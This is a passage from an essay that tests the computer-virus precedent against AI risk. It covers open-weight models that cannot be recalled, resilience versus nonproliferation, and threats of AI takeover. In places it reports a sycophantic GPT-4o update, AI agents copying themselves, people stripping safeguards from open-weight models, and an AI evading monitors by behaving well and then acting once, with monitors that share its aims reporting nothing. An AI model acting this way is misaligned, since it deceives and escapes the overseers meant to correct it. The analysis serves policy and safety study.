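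Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, found it puzzling in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005) that Kurzweil's section on dangers described scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI. Kurzweil had written that AI would reflect our values "because it will be us". Hibbard asked who "us" was, and expected it to be the rich and powerful first. He also pointed out that Kurzweil wanted an open market for AI but had joined Joy in arguing against publishing the 1918 flu genome.

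Hibbard rejected the claim that no technical strategy could work. He argued that engineers could design an intelligent machine that would not want to get around its safeguards. Because other people might build machines without such values, he wanted society to invest in compliant AI systems that could help find and eliminate those machines.

This is a good answer to Kurzweil's logic, since a machine's superior intelligence does not threaten a safeguard the machine does not want to defeat. But it makes the virus precedent less relevant, because antivirus firms never had to give viruses better goals or consider whether their own scanners had hidden ones.

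### Misuse and machines with their own aims

Premise 5 looks very different depending on whether the harm comes from a person using AI, for example to break into a bank, or from an AI system pursuing an aim that neither its maker nor its user gave it. The table compares the two dangers on four conditions that helped software defenders.

| Condition | People misusing AI | AI systems with their own aims |
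|---|---|---|
| Defenders can share samples | Often, because AI companies can see how customers use the models they host | Only if the system reveals itself |
| Defenders can distribute a patch | Yes for software under attack, but not for a human body or a trusting employee | Yes for a hosted model, if engineers can find the cause |
| Victims can restore what they lost | Usually, if they lost data | Only from copies the system could not reach |
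| Failures are survivable | Mostly so far, but perhaps not if someone uses AI to start a pandemic | Probably if the system is weak, but perhaps not if it is much more capable than people |

The virus precedent fits the misuse of AI better than it fits an AI system that is itself the attacker. A criminal who uses an AI model still has a criminal's aims, and the victim can use a similar model for defense. In that case it at least makes sense to ask which side gains from better tools, a question Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled for software flaws. If the AI system is the attacker, a defender who uses a similar system may be relying on something with the same fault.

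In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that society should handle misuse mainly by adapting to it, as it has to other technologies that put powerful tools in bad hands. She says explicitly that her argument does not cover an AI takeover. People have no experience with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work in that case.

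### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it faster than Microsoft can patch Windows, because customers don't have to install anything. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version.

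OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The company had published that model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it privately, and people were downloading this one more than three million times a month. OpenAI can release a better version, but it cannot delete the copies or see what people do with them. A closed model would pose the same problem if a thief, or the model itself, copied its weights to other computers. In controlled tests, some AI agents have copied themselves.

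The owner of a vulnerable computer usually wants it patched, but someone who uses an AI model to write scam messages does not want a corrected version that refuses. Users can also switch off the filters that come with an open-weight model and remove its trained refusals by training it further. Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of text models to disable their safeguards.

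Computer viruses, like released AI models, could not be recalled. Nobody could retrieve every copy of Melissa, but defenders coped because they could change the computers it attacked. An irreversible release is therefore less worrying if the model helps people attack software than if it helps them make a pathogen, because defenders can't patch people the way they patch software.

A developer could avoid some of the danger by keeping certain material out of a model's training data, which is a form of fine-grained relinquishment. In some experiments this greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, but one version did not work for gpt-oss. The approach is harder to apply to hacking because defenders need much of the same knowledge.

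Delay is another option. Toner points out that the cost of matching a given ability falls quickly once someone has achieved it. If it fell tenfold a year, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $100,000 to match three years later, so permanent restrictions would have to cover more and more people. She prefers to treat the time before an ability becomes widespread as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders prepare for attacks they can already foresee.

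The buffer is now short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed ones. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Cobalt's customers, who fix their most serious flaws in little more than a month, could finish several rounds of repairs in that time. But even the unusually fast COVID-19 vaccine took most of a year, and the American rule on hospital security is still unfinished. The buffer may be long enough for a well-run software company, but not for a hospital or a vaccine maker unless it starts work before anyone has demonstrated the danger.

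### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known modern version of Kurzweil's argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the Internet and expect its effects to unfold over decades. They want policymakers to focus on resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm. Except in a few cases, they reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI.

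A request to a model often doesn't show what the output is for. An advertiser and a fraudster could make the same request for a persuasive e-mail. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that the main defenses, such as e-mail filters, secure browsers and staff training, must be where attacks arrive. If companies made models useless for finding software flaws, defenders would lose a valuable tool, while determined attackers could train their own models.

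They add that nonproliferation would make many products depend on a few models, so one flaw could affect them all. Their example is the worms that attacked Windows in the 2000s. But those worms became rare while almost everyone still used Windows, largely because Microsoft could change the settings on millions of computers. Relying on a single supplier made the attacks worse but also made the fix easier to distribute. For AI, this supports making a dominant supplier careful as much as it supports having many suppliers.

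*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, returns to the example of worms. It says that people defended themselves by paying researchers to report flaws, testing software automatically, and improving browsers, operating systems and patching, rather than by restricting access to computers or the Internet. This is very close to premise 2.

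However, Kapoor and Narayanan are more careful than Kurzweil was. They concede that attackers completely upset the balance for a time, and that government action could plausibly have reduced the harm. Kurzweil expected an immune system for nanotechnology to develop even without deliberate effort, while Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience against AI will take planning and money, particularly for schools, hospitals and power grids.

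They also allow for some restraint. The interventions they call extraordinary tend to come before there is evidence of harm, restrict people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. Microsoft's removal of AutoRun for USB sticks did none of these things. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, and that restricting access might help in the short run. The software record supports this position better than it supports a blanket preference for defense over giving up a technology.

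Kapoor and Narayanan's essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is different because its dangers can surprise even its developers. He thinks this justifies letting the government stop companies from selling products it considers too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to control open-weight models, and perhaps access to hosted ones. Nuclear controls could focus on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but the techniques for building AI are widely known.

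That is a strong objection to permanent restrictions. But their own proposal requires many institutions to act, and they admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work. The slow progress on hospital security suggests they are right. A government that cannot protect hospitals quickly might still be able to delay a release by a few months, and the fact that it builds resilience badly is also a reason to want the delay.

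Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting which AI systems people develop and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They recommended adaptation as a complement to such limits.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) also revives Kurzweil's metaphor, calling for a "digital immune system" of AI models that learn what normal activity looks like and react to anything unusual before people notice. Antivirus firms tried a simpler version in the early 1990s, and false alarms were the main difficulty. If a system checks a million events a day and wrongly reacts to one in a thousand, it interrupts legitimate work 1,000 times a day. Better models should lower the error rate, but each error does more damage when the system acts before anyone can check it.

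### Why AI research may be harder to patch

Researchers borrowed lessons from computer security well before these essays. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but at first withheld the larger versions, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments familiar from software, including that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat.

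Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that these arguments might not carry over to AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can usually write a complete patch within weeks and distribute it cheaply. Other fields lack some of these advantages. In 2003, for example, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing the locks in each building by hand.

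AI can take the place of a person in a conversation, so its misuse often exploits social customs rather than flaws in code. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The fraud worked because people recognize one another by voice, a useful habit that no software update can remove. A company can tell its staff to call back before sending money, but every company has to adopt the rule, and every employee has to remember it.

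Detection may not solve the problem of AI-generated fakes. Researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that they could study such articles. Their detector caught many of them, but the ones it missed were harder to detect unless the researchers retrained it on many of those articles. An attacker with a copy of a detector can likewise use it to select fakes that will pass. Detecting fake voices might also require monitoring everyone's calls.

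Shevlane and Dafoe thought that publishing a discovery most helps attackers who have the skill to use it but not to make it themselves. Published weights extend this group to people who could never afford to train a model. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not consider the benefits of openness beyond security, which might still outweigh the harm.

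This is consistent with Dafoe's work with Garfinkel, which found that more searching for flaws could eventually help software defenders. A program has a limited number of flaws, and a defender can remove them one by one, but nobody can do the same with the reasons people trust each other.

The International Center for Law and Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that AI security will look more like cybersecurity or fraud prevention than nonproliferation, but the first two fields have very different records. Society has apparently had more trouble protecting people from deception than computers from malware. The FBI's figures for 2025 offer some support for this, since fraud causes most of the reported losses and malware hardly any, although the malware figure is much too low. If AI mostly makes deception easier, the record of computer viruses is too optimistic a guide.

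Narayanan and Kapoor could point to e-mail filters, which stop a great deal of fraud without changing human nature. But the world has probably spent far more on stopping spam than spammers have earned from it.

### When the defender may share the fault

Narayanan and Kapoor extend their case for resilience to AI systems that act against their makers' wishes. Secure infrastructure would help against both human and machine intruders, and engineers can examine a model's internal workings, which they cannot do with a human attacker. Companies would also try a system in minor jobs before giving it important ones, so a system that interpreted its orders far too literally would fail early. They consider catastrophe from such systems a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero.

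The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that ordinary computer security relies on assumptions that a hostile superintelligence would break. People know which programs they can trust, such as their spam filters, their attackers usually have fewer resources than a state, and hackers do not overthrow the legal system that forbids hacking. Intelligence agencies can't assume that everyone inside is loyal, so they check whether their own employees are spies as well as securing their computers.

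The AI Futures forecasters agree that monitoring and similar controls are valuable while AI is near the human level. They expect AI to far surpass that level soon, and in 2025 they thought it would begin a rapid cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how capable AI will become and how fast. They also object to setting a risk aside because it is speculative. They point out that in early 2020 some people dismissed the chance of a COVID-19 pandemic because it still depended on unproven assumptions.

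The virus record is a poor guide here. Viruses spread whether or not anyone was watching, so defenders kept getting samples. Suppose monitors notice half of an AI system's harmful actions. If the system acts 20 times, they have about a one in a million chance of missing every action. If it behaves well until it can do serious harm and then acts once, they have a one in two chance of missing it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they see it as an engineering problem that better tests can address. The history of antivirus software cannot show whether they are right, because viruses never had to pass a test.

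Using AI systems as guards, as Hibbard proposed, helps only if their faults differ from those of the systems they watch. If one monitor misses 10 percent of harmful actions, adding an equally accurate one with unrelated weaknesses reduces this to 1 percent, but adding a copy of the first leaves it at 10 percent. Monitors that share the aims of the system they watch may report nothing.

Identical copies of a model give defenders one advantage, which is that a fault engineers find in one copy is present in all of them. One discovery can therefore protect many copies, as one virus signature can protect many computers, if the engineers control the copies and know how to correct the fault.

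Even organizations that cite cybersecurity as a model do not rely on it for the danger of AI systems that people cannot control. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI credited cybersecurity with reducing the Internet's risks to a level society could live with, and called for a similar "resilience ecosystem" for AI. It also said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. The OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants when its resilience program appeared in 2026. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists cyber-resilience and the safety of AI models as separate areas of that program.

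Some people still hope for a defense that would stop even a superintelligence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that such a defense would also work against a rogue state or a company trying to seize power, and would remove the existential risk from open models. If one were built, Kurzweil's precedent would apply to AI after all.

No comparable defense exists against a hostile AI that has spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three emergency measures for RAND. These were sending out specialized AI tools against the hostile AI, which is the closest equivalent to antivirus software, shutting down the global Internet, and disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of the three was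 reliable, and each could cause enormous damage. Kurzweil counted the defense against viruses as a success because the damage was small compared with the benefit of computers and communication links. Shutting down the Internet or disabling electronics would sacrifice one or both of these, at least for a time.
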